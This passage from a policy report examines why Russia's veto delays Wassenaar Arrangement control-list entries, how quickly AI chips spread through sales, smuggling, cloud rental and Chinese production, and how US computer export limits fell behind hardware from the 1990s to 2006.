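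The most specific report is about quantum technology. Brockmann and Héau write that Russia reportedly blocked American proposals to control certain quantum technologies. They cite a public talk by Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, whose government had made the proposals. For chipmaking equipment, their evidence is a prediction from 2023. The Netherlands planned to propose an entry based on its new national controls, but the Dutch trade minister thought consensus was unlikely and said Russia might block it.

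Later accounts are firmer but less detailed. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, which covers 2025, says several additions failed because of a Russian veto. WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) describes a briefing by the European Parliament's research service on the EU's decision to control technologies that Russia had blocked. The new EU entries covered quantum computers, equipment for making and testing chips, and advanced computing circuits. They also covered peptide synthesisers, which fall under the chemical and biological weapons group. Russia has no seat in that group, so not every item the EU added was one Russia had vetoed.

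Revenko and Revenko write that proposals to list items with wide civilian uses sometimes fail because the Russian delegation objects, and they count this among the benefits of Russia's membership. Their Russian-language article, *Political and Economic Aspects of Russia's Participation in the Wassenaar Arrangement*, was written after the December 2015 plenary. One of the two had spent ten years working on the Arrangement for Russia, starting with the negotiations that created it.

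Russia was therefore blocking entries long before 2022, and people on both sides say so. Outsiders cannot establish whether Russia was alone. A government that dislikes a proposal has little reason to annoy Washington by saying so if it expects Russia to object anyway. Brockmann and Héau write of "one or a small number" of states blocking appointments across the groups, and the same may be true of list entries. Some proposals that Russia stopped might have met objections from another government if Russia had stayed silent.

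### Russia's reasons for staying

Revenko and Revenko give four reasons for Russia to belong to export control groups. Membership supports its standing as a world power whose voice others must take into account, lets it contribute to international stability, and gives it a say in decisions that affect its exporters. Those exporters also benefit when members remove their products from the lists.

Russia's remaining reason for membership is partly defensive. The groups design their controls for exports to non-members, so belonging ensures that the controls are not directed at Russia. The two authors add that governments more readily license advanced goods for a fellow member. Under CoCom, they note, the Soviet Union had to buy controlled goods through intermediaries at higher prices, and often could not get them at all. They also credit Russia with proposing the promise that the Wassenaar Arrangement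 would not be directed against any state or group of states.

The war removed one of these benefits and left the others. Most countries that make advanced goods no longer license them for Russia, regardless of its membership. Brockmann notes that the United States, the EU and their partners based their trade restrictions partly on the export control groups' lists. When Russia accepts a new entry, it may therefore be helping to extend the restrictions on what it can buy. That gives it a motive to refuse entries on chips, though this is an inference and Moscow has not said so. *A new configuration of strategic trade control regimes?* (2024), an expert meeting summary from the University of Liège's European Studies Unit, describes Russia's obstruction as a response to the sanctions.

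Russian officials defend consensus as a matter of equality between states. In October 2025, a deputy director in the Russian foreign ministry said that deciding everything by consensus in a new United Nations body on information security would ensure equal participation for every state (Vorontsov (2025), in *Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*). He also complained that a narrow circle of governments was drafting standards on military AI and would then present them to everyone else. He was not talking about the Wassenaar Arrangement, which is also a small group, with 42 members, and whose lists many non-members adopt. But the speech suggests how Moscow would answer a proposal to replace consensus with voting there.

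### Why the others cannot expel it

The members have no procedure for expelling a member. CSIS points out that removing Russia would require a unanimous decision, so Russia would have to vote for its own removal. Switching to majority voting first would not help, because that change also requires unanimity.

Russia is unlikely to leave voluntarily, since it would give up its veto and gain nothing obvious. CSIS adds that trying to force it out could drive away other members too. The nearest precedent CSIS offers is the South American trade bloc Mercosur, which suspended Venezuela indefinitely in 2016.

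Members could in theory abandon the Arrangement and start again without Russia. But many governments' laws rely on the Wassenaar lists, and dissolving the body that maintains the lists could leave those laws without a basis. American and European officials discussed a "Wassenaar minus one" in January 2024 without reaching a conclusion. Meanwhile, many governments have adopted the blocked controls in parallel.

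The same rule lets any member block new members from joining. Montenegro, a NATO country, began trying to join about ten years ago and believes it has met all the formal conditions. According to a Montenegrin government document reported in The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control*, the final decision will depend particularly on Russia's position. The other members therefore cannot dilute Russia's influence by admitting allies, and each new member would add another veto.

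### Whether a vote would have produced agreement

Russia's veto is one possible explanation for the delay, and an appealing one because it blames a single country. The entries may instead have been hard to write, or the members may have wanted different things. In either case, a majority vote would not have helped much.

There is good evidence that drafting was difficult, at least at first. Brockmann, drawing on an October 2022 presentation by the Wassenaar Secretariat, wrote that proposals on quantum technologies, 3D printing, communications interception and drone jamming would probably need more time "irrespective of the geopolitical situation". The European Studies Unit also reports that the technical discussions on quantum computing were hard to conclude. SIPRI says more generally that additions can take a long time even when Russia does not object.

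Technical difficulty may explain why quantum computers were not on the list in 2022, but this explanation was much weaker by 2024 and is a poor one for their absence at the end of 2025. CSIS counted eleven countries besides the United States that had introduced or announced similar controls on certain emerging technologies, such as quantum computing or semiconductors. These countries must have had a text that their lawyers and licensing officers could use. SIPRI writes that the members had discussed such controls within the Arrangement before governments adopted them separately.

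The disagreement about aims is mostly about China. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. According to SWP, its allies had neither explicitly consented nor committed to join. Many Europeans saw a coalition against Chinese interests as a provocation that would endanger trade and investment. Germany in particular wanted to keep good relations with Washington while doing business with China. These governments disagreed so much about the purpose of a common policy that no voting rule would have produced one.

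Winning a vote to list AI chips would not have given the United States what it wanted, because each member decides on its own licences. A government that voted for the listing could still approve every sale to China. Brockmann objects that American critics often judge the export control groups by how well they serve geopolitical competition, when their members set them up to prevent proliferation and instability. That is a reasonable defence of the Arrangement, but it implies that the Arrangement cannot do what those critics want.

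The response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine shows how much a shared aim matters. In February 2022, the month of the invasion, the United States and 37 other countries formed a coalition to restrict exports to Russia. Their restrictions went far beyond the Wassenaar controls, and they didn't need a plenary to adopt them. They were also able to move quickly partly because they could copy lists that members of the export control groups had spent years negotiating.

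For some items, though, the members' later behaviour suggests that a vote would have succeeded. By late 2025 the EU had put quantum computers and chipmaking equipment on a list that binds 26 Wassenaar members. Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, Norway and the United States had adopted controls on at least some of the same technologies. These 32 countries are just over three-quarters of the 42 members. A government willing to restrict its own exporters would presumably also vote to restrict everyone else's, so these items might have been added even under a rule requiring a three-quarters majority.

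In October 2022 the United States was largely alone in adopting such controls, and by the end of 2024, before the EU acted as a whole, only about 13 members had adopted or announced them. Other governments may have been ready to agree earlier and waited, hoping for a Wassenaar decision, but their conduct does not prove it. The consensus rule therefore explains little of the delay in the first year or so after the American measures of 2022, but much more of it by 2025, when a large majority of members had acted and Russia was still objecting.

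### What the members would lose by voting

Supporters of consensus argue that governments carry out what they have accepted. This matters because nobody can punish a member that leaves an entry out of its national law. At the October 2023 meeting that the European Studies Unit summarised, academics, officials and industry specialists considered what would happen if the export control groups abolished the rule. They expected faster adaptation and an end to vetoes. But they also thought outvoted members would be less inclined to comply, governments would spend their time building majorities instead of discussing technical questions, and some states might be excluded in practice.

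Some participants rated giving up the consensus rule among the best options for preventing proliferation, and others rated it among the worst. They found it easier to see why this was unlikely, since states prefer consensus and would need unanimity to abandon it.

The argument about compliance is plausible but has little evidence to support it. The late and untracked adoption that GAO described in 2002 shows that consent does not guarantee prompt action. Consent may still make eventual action more likely, but the Arrangement has never tried majority voting, so nobody has been able to compare the two.

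An outvoted member's compliance matters more when that member is a major supplier of the listed item. If a majority listed advanced lithography machines over Dutch objections and the Netherlands ignored the entry, the control would have almost no effect. If Russia were outvoted and ignored the entry, the control would lose little of its effect, because Russia is not a significant supplier of these machines. The consensus rule lets either government block the entry.

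Supporters also value the Arrangement's wide membership, and doubt that governments would stay if they had to accept decisions they had opposed. SWP argues that controls imposed by a small coalition can give a false sense of security if outsiders sell the same goods, and that the Arrangement therefore benefits from including Russia and India. On the disputed satellite case, SWP reports that the American market share fell from 73% to 25% in the decade after the United States tightened its controls in 1999.

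For weapons and aerospace technology, the risk of undercutting is a good reason to keep Russia in Wassenaar. Russia has large industries in both fields, and membership at least commits it to the common lists. The argument is much weaker for AI hardware. Russia makes neither advanced AI chips nor the machines to produce them, and the most important outside suppliers, Taiwan and China, are not members. Members that want to prevent undercutting in this trade need Taiwan's cooperation far more than Russia's, and they can seek it without a Wassenaar decision.

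## How fast advanced chips spread once they are on sale

An entry on AI chips takes about 21 months to get from a proposal into European law, even when no government objects, and manufacturers keep selling chips in the meantime. The harm from the delay depends on how many chips they sell, who ends up using them, and whether anyone else learns to make them.

Chips and the abilities that go with them spread through five channels: legal sales, resale and smuggling, rental of computing power in foreign data centres, production by new makers, and the transfer of know-how. A control-list entry on AI chips directly controls only legal sales. It also turns some resale into smuggling, which customs officers and police then have to stop. It does not cover a customer who uses a chip over the internet, a company that makes chips in its own country, or an engineer who changes jobs. Governments can control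 some of that activity with entries on machines, memory or technical data, but each entry needs its own agreement.

### New chips and the growing stock

Nvidia, the American company whose chips supply more than 60% of the world's AI computing power, began selling its H100 processor in the third quarter of 2022. The B200, about 2.5 times as fast at the 8-bit calculations that AI models commonly use, followed in the fourth quarter of 2024, and an upgrade called the B300 in the second quarter of 2025. These dates come from a sales table by Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI. Nvidia began shipping the next generation, Rubin, in the second half of 2026. A new generation therefore arrives roughly every two years, about as long as a Wassenaar entry takes to become law.

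If a government had proposed a Wassenaar control-list entry for the H100 in March 2023 and nobody had objected, European law would have required an export licence from about November 2024, when Nvidia was already selling the B200. By the end of September 2024, Nvidia had sold about 2.9 million H100s and H200s (the H200 is an H100 with more memory), more than two-thirds of the 4.3 million it sold up to October 2025. An entry with a speed threshold would also have covered the B200, so although late for the H100, it would have been roughly on time for the next generation.

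Because chips differ so much in speed, researchers count them in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. A million chips, each 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a doubling time of seven months, with a 90% confidence interval of six to eight, by fitting one trend to all sales since 2022. Those sales included 2023, when quarterly sales grew roughly sixfold a year. Growth may have slowed again recently, but Epoch AI cautions that this could be a temporary dip between chip generations, since Nvidia had not yet recorded any Rubin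 sales by July 2026.

These rates describe sales. The stock, meaning all chips sold so far, grows at the same rate as sales if that rate is steady, and somewhat faster for a while after sales growth slows. That fits Epoch AI's estimate that the stock tripled in 2025 while new installations grew 2.7-fold. By November 2026, Epoch AI put the annual growth of computing capacity at 2.6-fold, so nine months is a reasonable doubling time for the stock as well.

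These figures all rest on company accounts, reported prices and analysts' estimates. Most confidence intervals for individual chips span about a factor of two. The count also leaves out smaller makers and still includes retired chips. Such errors affect the estimated size of the stock more than its estimated growth rate, unless they change a lot from year to year.

### Where the legal sales go

AI hardware is on sale around the world before Wassenaar members can agree to control it, but most of it goes to the United States. Epoch AI estimates from customs records and production data that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips made there. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Adding a chip to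 the Wassenaar control list is meant to control the much smaller flow to other buyers.

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, whose count leaves out smuggled chips. Part of this share was H20s, slower chips that Nvidia designed to stay within American export limits. China legally imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, before the United States began requiring a licence for them in April 2025.

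Adding a chip to a control list restricts legal sales more effectively than other channels, but a government can still approve those sales. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would approve sales of the H200 to China. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, describes the H200 as the most powerful AI chip the administration had ever approved for that market.

### Resale and smuggling

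In *Written Testimony* to a US House committee, Allen says there is no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before October 2023, when the United States tightened its controls. Industry sources told him that large smuggling operations were under way by early 2024.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's.

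The researchers estimated the total from both ends of the trade. At the export end, they added up the diversions alleged in indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for about nine-tenths of that. In one, US prosecutors have charged employees of the server maker Supermicro. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that reportedly imported tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia could find in its data centres. The researchers then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. Their central guess was that a quarter of smuggling is detected, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

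For the Chinese side, they multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each might sell in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who avoid dealers. The export-side estimate was about 530,000 H100-equivalents, and the Chinese-side estimate was about 700,000.

The agreement is encouraging, but both totals depend on guesses about unobserved smuggling, and both draw on some of the same press reports. Other estimates provide little independent support. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s. It called this data patchy and probably unreliable. Overall, it estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended that work to estimate 452,000 H100-equivalents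 by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI used parts of the same CNAS model for its dealer calculation.

Trade statistics are better used as a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. C4ADS, a Washington research group that investigates illicit trade, found much less in individual records. It traced 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth about $13.4 million in total, and says its counts almost certainly understate the problem (C4ADS, 2026).

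Smuggling seems to grow with the market. The central estimates of smuggled computing power are 159,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 480,000 for 2025, or roughly 3% of world sales in each year. If that share held as sales grew, smugglers would move far more computing power every year without getting better at avoiding inspectors.

Adding a chip to the control list does little by itself to stop this trade, because a dealer in a non-member country such as Malaysia or Singapore can resell the chip after it arrives. Stopping the resale requires inspections, cooperation from the local government, or American rules that still apply once the chip is abroad. These measures can also come late. C4ADS estimates that Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. The United States did not restrict sales to the company and six affiliates until November 2026, according to *US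 blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* (Shilov, 2026).

### Renting computing power abroad

A Chinese company can also use advanced chips without importing any. It can, for example, rent time on processors in Malaysia, send its data over the internet and receive a trained model or an answer. Export control law treats the chip as exported to Malaysia, where it stays.

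American rules generally allowed data centres to supply computing power to Chinese companies, apart from certain banned uses and customers, until November, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extended licensing to data centres that supply large amounts of it. A Wassenaar entry on chips would apply only when an exporter shipped them to the data centre. Officials could refuse the export licence or attach conditions about the data centre's customers, but they would have to do so before they knew who those customers would be.

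Nobody has a good figure for how much computing power China rents from cloud companies. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are available for commercial rent, and treats this as an upper bound on China's use. That is more than four times the computing power inside China, which the smuggling estimate implies is about 2 million H100-equivalents. Chinese customers certainly use much less than the upper bound, because companies everywhere else rent from the same pool. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China is using this capacity without something like a "know your customer" rule requiring cloud companies to identify their clients.

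This channel is the least well measured of the five and possibly the largest. It is also the easiest to close after the fact, because a government with authority over the data centre can order it to drop a customer but cannot recover a chip from a warehouse in Shenzhen.

### New makers

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, made about 800,000 of its Ascend processors in 2025, and Epoch AI expects 1.5 million in 2026. Nvidia sold 4.5 million chips in 2025 and should sell about 5.9 million in 2026. The gap in computing power is much wider than the gap in units, because Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Huawei's 2026 output would be equivalent to about 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, which puts Huawei at less than 4% of Nvidia's total, or 6% at the edge of the confidence intervals.

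Epoch AI derived the 2026 figure from the supply of memory, which currently limits production more than anything else does. Most AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, made by stacking memory chips on top of one another, and Chinese companies are only beginning to make it in quantity. The estimate divides Huawei's 1.5 million chips by where their memory comes from:

| Source of memory | Ascend chips in 2026 |
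|---|---|
| Slower, conventional memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| High-bandwidth memory from an old stockpile or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

Buyers can stockpile parts when they see a control coming. Before American controls on memory took effect in December 2024, Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign memory, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. Many of the processors in Huawei's main 2025 chip also came from TSMC in Taiwan. A good part of what looks like Chinese production was therefore assembly from foreign parts.

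If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Its output would rise from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028 if measured by how fast the chips move data to and from memory. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Huawei might make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, still less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. These projections depend on forecasts of factory expansion and on Huawei's published plans, so the later ones are less reliable. They also leave out Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and others, which are expanding production of their own chips.

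In 2025, smuggling added nearly as much computing power to China as Huawei produced. The central estimate for smuggling is 480,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI puts Huawei's output at about 530,000.

A control-list entry on AI chips cannot restrict China's own production of them, and may encourage it by reserving the Chinese market for Chinese suppliers. Entries on chipmaking equipment, memory and design software can slow that production.

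### Know-how

The Wassenaar lists control some know-how as "technology", meaning the technical information needed to develop, make or use a listed item, but they exempt published information and basic research. They also do little to control the experience that workers gain on the job. The Dutch lithography company ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron, for example, hire local engineers to service their machines in Chinese factories. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out that if the two companies left, those engineers would still be in China and available for hire.

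But know-how can also spread slowly even without export controls. Programmers have spent years building on Nvidia's software, and Huawei's equivalent is harder to work with. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI names manufacturing and weak software as the two main obstacles to Chinese chips.

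Models trained on advanced chips spread faster than the chips themselves. Developers of open-weight models publish the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download and run it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed models since January 2026. In cyber capabilities the gap is six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Both gaps are shorter than the nine months between a March proposal and a December plenary. A country that cannot buy the newest chips can therefore still use models trained on them elsewhere, although it needs some chips to run those models on a large scale.

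### What a delay costs

If the stock doubles every d months and a control arrives L months after a government proposes it, the stock grows in the meantime by a factor of 2^(L/d). With a doubling time of 10 months and a delay of 24 months, the factor is 2^2.4, or about 5.3. With the current estimate of nine months for the doubling time, it is about 6.3.

The table applies the model to the delays calculated earlier for the Wassenaar process. The seven-month column uses Epoch AI's older estimate, and the twelve-month column assumes a marked slowdown.

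| Case | Delay (months) | Growth if the stock doubles every 7 months | Every 9 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed in the first year, fastest American rule since 2017 | 14 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| Agreed in the first year, recent EU practice | 21 | 8.0 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Agreed in the second year, recent EU practice | 33 | 26 | 13 | 6.7 |
| Agreed in the third year, recent EU practice | 45 | 86 | 32 | 13 |

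Recent growth was faster than the nine-month column suggests. Cumulative sales rose from about 1 million H100-equivalents by September 2023 to 16.5 million by September 2025, a sixteenfold increase in two years. The true increase was somewhat smaller because the data for 2022 and 2023 cover only Nvidia and Google.

Estimates of growth also depend on how capacity is measured. Epoch AI's newer index of how well hardware runs AI agents also accounts for memory and the links between chips. By that index, capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year. At that rate, it would grow about 21-fold during a two-year delay.

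The same growth also helps a late control, because the chips sold before it takes effect become a shrinking share of the total. After 24 months they make up 2^(−24/d) of the stock, which is 19% with a doubling time of 10 months and 16% with nine. This share does not depend on the delay L, so it falls just as quickly after a late control as after an early one. The sales data are consistent with this decline. Chips sold in the first nine months of 2022 amounted to about 200,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 1% of the total three years later. Including chips from before 2022 would raise that share, but probably not beyond a few per cent.

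If a country holds 10% of the world's AI computing power when a perfectly effective control begins, and gets no more, its share two years later would be 1.6%, but it would still have every chip it started with. Whether the control has succeeded depends on its purpose. If a government wants to stay ahead in AI, the other country's share matters, and a control that arrives two years late can still achieve much of that aim. If it wants to keep the other country's military from having enough computing power for a particular task, the absolute amount matters, and a late control may come after the country already has enough.

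The model leaves out three effects that make delay more harmful. A company that buys chips early can train models, write software and develop skills, and it keeps all of them after the supply stops. Buyers who expect a control also order more before it begins, as the memory stockpile shows, so the stock in the target country can grow faster than the world's during the delay. Even after a control began, China would keep adding chips through smuggling and its own production, so its share would fall more slowly than in the example.

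Other omissions work in the opposite direction. Old chips wear out or use too much electricity to be worth running. The model also counts the whole world's stock as a loss, although most of the chips are in the United States, where a listing would not affect them.

### Many users, few makers

This growth is not necessarily all a failure of control, because anyone with enough money can use an AI chip but very few companies can make a good one. TSMC manufactures nearly all the most advanced processors, three companies supply almost all the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML sells the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Many companies could assemble the mass-market computers of the 1990s from ordinary parts, but nobody can build a B200 that way, so millions of sales have not created another chip company equal to Nvidia.

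The Chinese evidence mostly supports the objection. Without ASML's most advanced lithography machines, SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, fits about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin. Epoch AI expects SMIC to stay at about half through 2030, and doubts that China will have its own advanced lithography machines before then. But ChinaTalk judges that Chinese etching and deposition equipment is already at or near the level needed for advanced chips, although the machines may be slower and in short supply.

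A buyer with a large stock of chips still has to come back for the next generation, so a government that missed the first sale can refuse the second. This is less true of lithography machines, because each one keeps printing chips for years, while a chip adds only a fixed amount of computing power. A machine shipped before a control takes effect therefore does more lasting damage to the control than a chip does, and buyers have reason to stockpile machines as well.

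Production can also matter without being competitive. The 880,000 H100-equivalents that Huawei is expected to make in 2026 are less than 4% of Nvidia's output, but more than four times what Nvidia sold worldwide in the first nine months of 2022. The small percentage is little reassurance to a government worried about a fixed level of military capability.

Because Wassenaar controls take so long to adopt, they work much better for chipmaking machines than for chips. A 21-month delay is long enough for the stock of AI chips to grow fivefold, but short compared with the years China needs to develop a replacement for ASML's best machines. The benefit depends on how many machines manufacturers ship before the control list entry becomes law.

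## What happened to controls on computers from the 1990s to the 2020s

Governments have limited computer exports by speed since the 1980s, so computers provide the longest test of the argument that controls cannot keep up with hardware. American limits fell behind the market several times, but the US government caused much of the delay itself. It also raised the limits sharply at least once before the products meant to justify the increase were common.

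### One number for every computer

In 1984 the United States and Japan, the main makers of supercomputers, agreed to control supercomputer exports jointly. They listed about ten machines by name, and added new ones that could perform more than 100 million floating-point operations (calculations on numbers with a decimal point) per second.

In June 1990 CoCom adopted a general measure called composite theoretical performance (CTP), expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The formula takes the speed of each processing element, adjusts it for the length of the numbers the element handles, and combines the results. An operation on 64-bit numbers counts in full, and one on 32-bit numbers counts as two-thirds of an operation. CoCom's members wanted a measure that did not depend on software, so CTP gives a machine's maximum rate of arithmetic rather than its speed on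 a particular job.

The United States and Japan set their limit at 195 MTOPS in 1991. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study for the US government, reports that makers of workstations, the powerful desktop machines that engineers used, then found that their products counted as supercomputers. It also reports that an employee of Silicon Graphics, a workstation maker, challenged President Clinton to raise the limit when he visited the company in February 1993.

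That September his administration proposed a limit of 2,000 MTOPS. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, says that Japan protested and would go no higher than 1,500. The new limit entered American law in February 1994. The two governments took only five months, much less than a Wassenaar change takes, but they still had to compromise.

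### Finding the lowest limit worth enforcing

Goodman and his colleagues tried to replace this bargaining with a repeatable method. They argued that a control on computers makes sense only if some important military tasks need a very fast computer, countries of concern have the skills to carry out those tasks, and governments can actually control the computers.

They began with the last condition and looked for the most powerful computer that governments could not realistically control. A machine was harder to control if it was small, cheap in its basic version, easy to upgrade, sold through dealers, or already in use in large numbers. Companies' estimates of how many units they could track ranged from about 200 to several thousand.

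In 1995, servers such as the Silicon Graphics Challenge were the best examples of computers that customers could make much more powerful after buying them. A customer could buy a basic version below the export limit for a few hundred thousand dollars or less, then add processor boards until it matched a machine costing over a million. The manufacturer would probably still know where the server was, but not how powerful it had become.

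Goodman and colleagues assumed that a computer model became uncontrollable about two years after its launch, when newer models were replacing it and a second-hand market had developed. On that basis, they put the lowest workable limit at about 4,200 MTOPS in 1995, 4,800 in 1996 and 7,600 in 1997, and expected it to pass 16,000 before 2000. They also checked what Russia, China and India could build for themselves, since a limit below that level would be pointless. All three countries were building machines from Western processors, and Western servers had overtaken most if not all of those machines.

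For the military test, they asked specialists for the smallest computer on which they could do each job usefully. That minimum tends to fall as software improves, while the computers that export controls can't restrict grow more powerful, so any given job can eventually be done on one of them. Many of the roughly 600 research, design and testing jobs they plotted needed less than 1,000 MTOPS. The American F-22 fighter, for example, was designed on a 958-MTOPS Cray. Designing a basic nuclear weapon no longer required a computer that controls could restrict either.

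Some jobs still needed powerful computers. One group, which included processing radar images and developing acoustic sensors, needed at least about 7,000 MTOPS. Another, which included military weather forecasting, needed at least about 10,000. The researchers therefore thought a limit of up to 7,000 would do little military harm, but advised against raising it to 10,000. They wanted the limit reviewed at least once a year, because they thought few detailed projections would stay accurate for much longer than that.

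Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998) concluded in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* that controls were still viable but much weaker. They found plenty of military uses for fast computers, but had a much harder time finding one that was extremely important, likely to interest a country of concern, and impossible to do well on a computer that anyone could get.

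### How the limit rose, and what the auditors said

The government used the 1995 study to set new limits, which varied by country. The table shows the general supercomputer limit before 1996 and the limit for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia from 1996 on. The server figures are estimates and forecasts from the 1995 study, and the Itanium and desktop figures come from McLoughlin and Fergusson.

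| Limit agreed or announced | MTOPS | Machines of the time (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | Some workstations: above 195 by early 1993 |
| December 1993 | 1,500 | Hard-to-control servers: 4,200 in 1995 |
| October 1995 | 7,000 | Hard-to-control servers: 4,800 in 1996, 7,600 in 1997 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Hard-to-control servers: above 16,000 before 2000 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | No figure |
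| August 2000 | 28,000 | No figure |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | No figure |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | One Itanium server processor: 6,500; new desktops in 2004: 6,000 to 12,000 |

The government raised the limit seven times in just over eight years. In the first four cases, common workstations or servers had already passed the old limit, or should have according to Goodman's forecasts. The case for the last three is weaker. If the performance level of uncontrollable servers had kept rising at the rate forecast for 1995 to 1997, it would have reached about 33,500 MTOPS by 2002, less than a fifth of the limit announced that January. The market may have grown faster than that, but the gap is large.

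*Export Controls* (1998), by the government's auditors at GAO, found that the 1995 study offered no empirical support for calling computers uncontrollable. The researchers called the costs of control intolerable without estimating them, and gave only vague cut-offs for factors such as the number of units sold. They also did not assess what countries of concern could do with fast computers, although the government had asked them to. Goodman replied that officials did not collect the necessary data.

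GAO was equally critical of the government for relaxing the limits without first analysing the threat. Officials could not explain why they required licences to sell military buyers computers above 2,000 MTOPS, when their own study had found that nobody could control machines below 4,000. In June 1998, more than two years after the change, the Department of Energy concluded that faster computers would help China's nuclear programme the most, especially if a ban on nuclear tests took effect.

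The auditors also found that foreign companies were not offering computers above 2,000 MTOPS freely to countries such as China and Russia. This counts against claims of foreign availability, but it does not refute Goodman's concern that American machines would reach such countries through dealers and resale. The evidence for that was mixed. Government agencies told GAO they had no cases of a country of concern illegally upgrading an American computer. But in 1997 a Hong Kong distributor allegedly sold a Sun Microsystems computer to a Chinese military research institute without a licence, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson. In the best-known case, an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to export violations over 17 computers that reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and paid a fine of $8.5 million.

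The forecasts are also difficult to check. The Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was then called, said in 1998 that the 1995 predictions had "proved correct" because computers above 2,000 MTOPS were widely available. But the study had predicted about 7,500 MTOPS for that period, so 2,000 was a much easier test.

GAO objected again to the increases of 2001 and 2002. President Bush's administration justified the limit of 190,000 MTOPS by saying that servers with 32 Itanium processors would soon be widely available. By August 2002, only one of the ten companies GAO surveyed had such a server, according to IT World Canada's *GAO: Tighten U.S. supercomputer export restrictions*. GAO called the decision "analytically weak" and apparently premature. Critics of slow controls rarely consider this error, in which a government removes a control too early because it expects the technology to spread.

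### Clusters of ordinary machines

Export controls limited the performance of individual computers, but by the 1990s a buyer could instead connect many slower ones, give each a share of the problem, and combine the results. The workstations, the network equipment and much of the software were on open sale. Composite theoretical performance (CTP), the measure used to set the limits, had no way to add up computers connected by a network, so each machine in a cluster could be legal to export however powerful the cluster became.

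In 1995, clusters could replace supercomputers for only some jobs. Some studies found that about 16 connected workstations could match more tightly integrated machines on a considerable number of jobs. Clusters worked well on problems with independent parts, such as some kinds of image analysis. They did badly on jobs such as weather prediction, where every processor needs frequent results from its neighbours, because their networks were typically 10 to 100 times worse in speed or delay than a supercomputer's internal connections. Goodman and colleagues therefore based their limit on single servers, but warned that the distinction between servers and clusters was becoming blurred.

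Five years later GAO concluded that controls on single machines were ineffective, because countries of concern could cluster computers that needed no licence. At about the same time, expert groups at CSIS and the Defense Department called for MTOPS to be dropped as a control measure. One alternative was to control the fast connections between computers, but American companies told GAO that only some high-end, proprietary network technology could be controlled.

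### The measure used since 2006

Wassenaar members replaced CTP with adjusted peak performance (APP) in December 2005, and the United States followed in 2006. APP counts only additions and multiplications on floating-point numbers of 64 bits or more. For each processor, an exporter multiplies the number of these operations per clock cycle by cycles per second and by a weighting factor. The factor is 0.9 for vector processors, which traditional supercomputers use to apply one instruction to a long row of numbers, and 0.3 for all others. The sum over all the processors is the computer's APP in weighted teraflops (WT), or weighted trillions of operations per second.

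Take a desktop of 2006 with two processor cores that each perform four such operations per cycle and run at 2.4 billion cycles per second:

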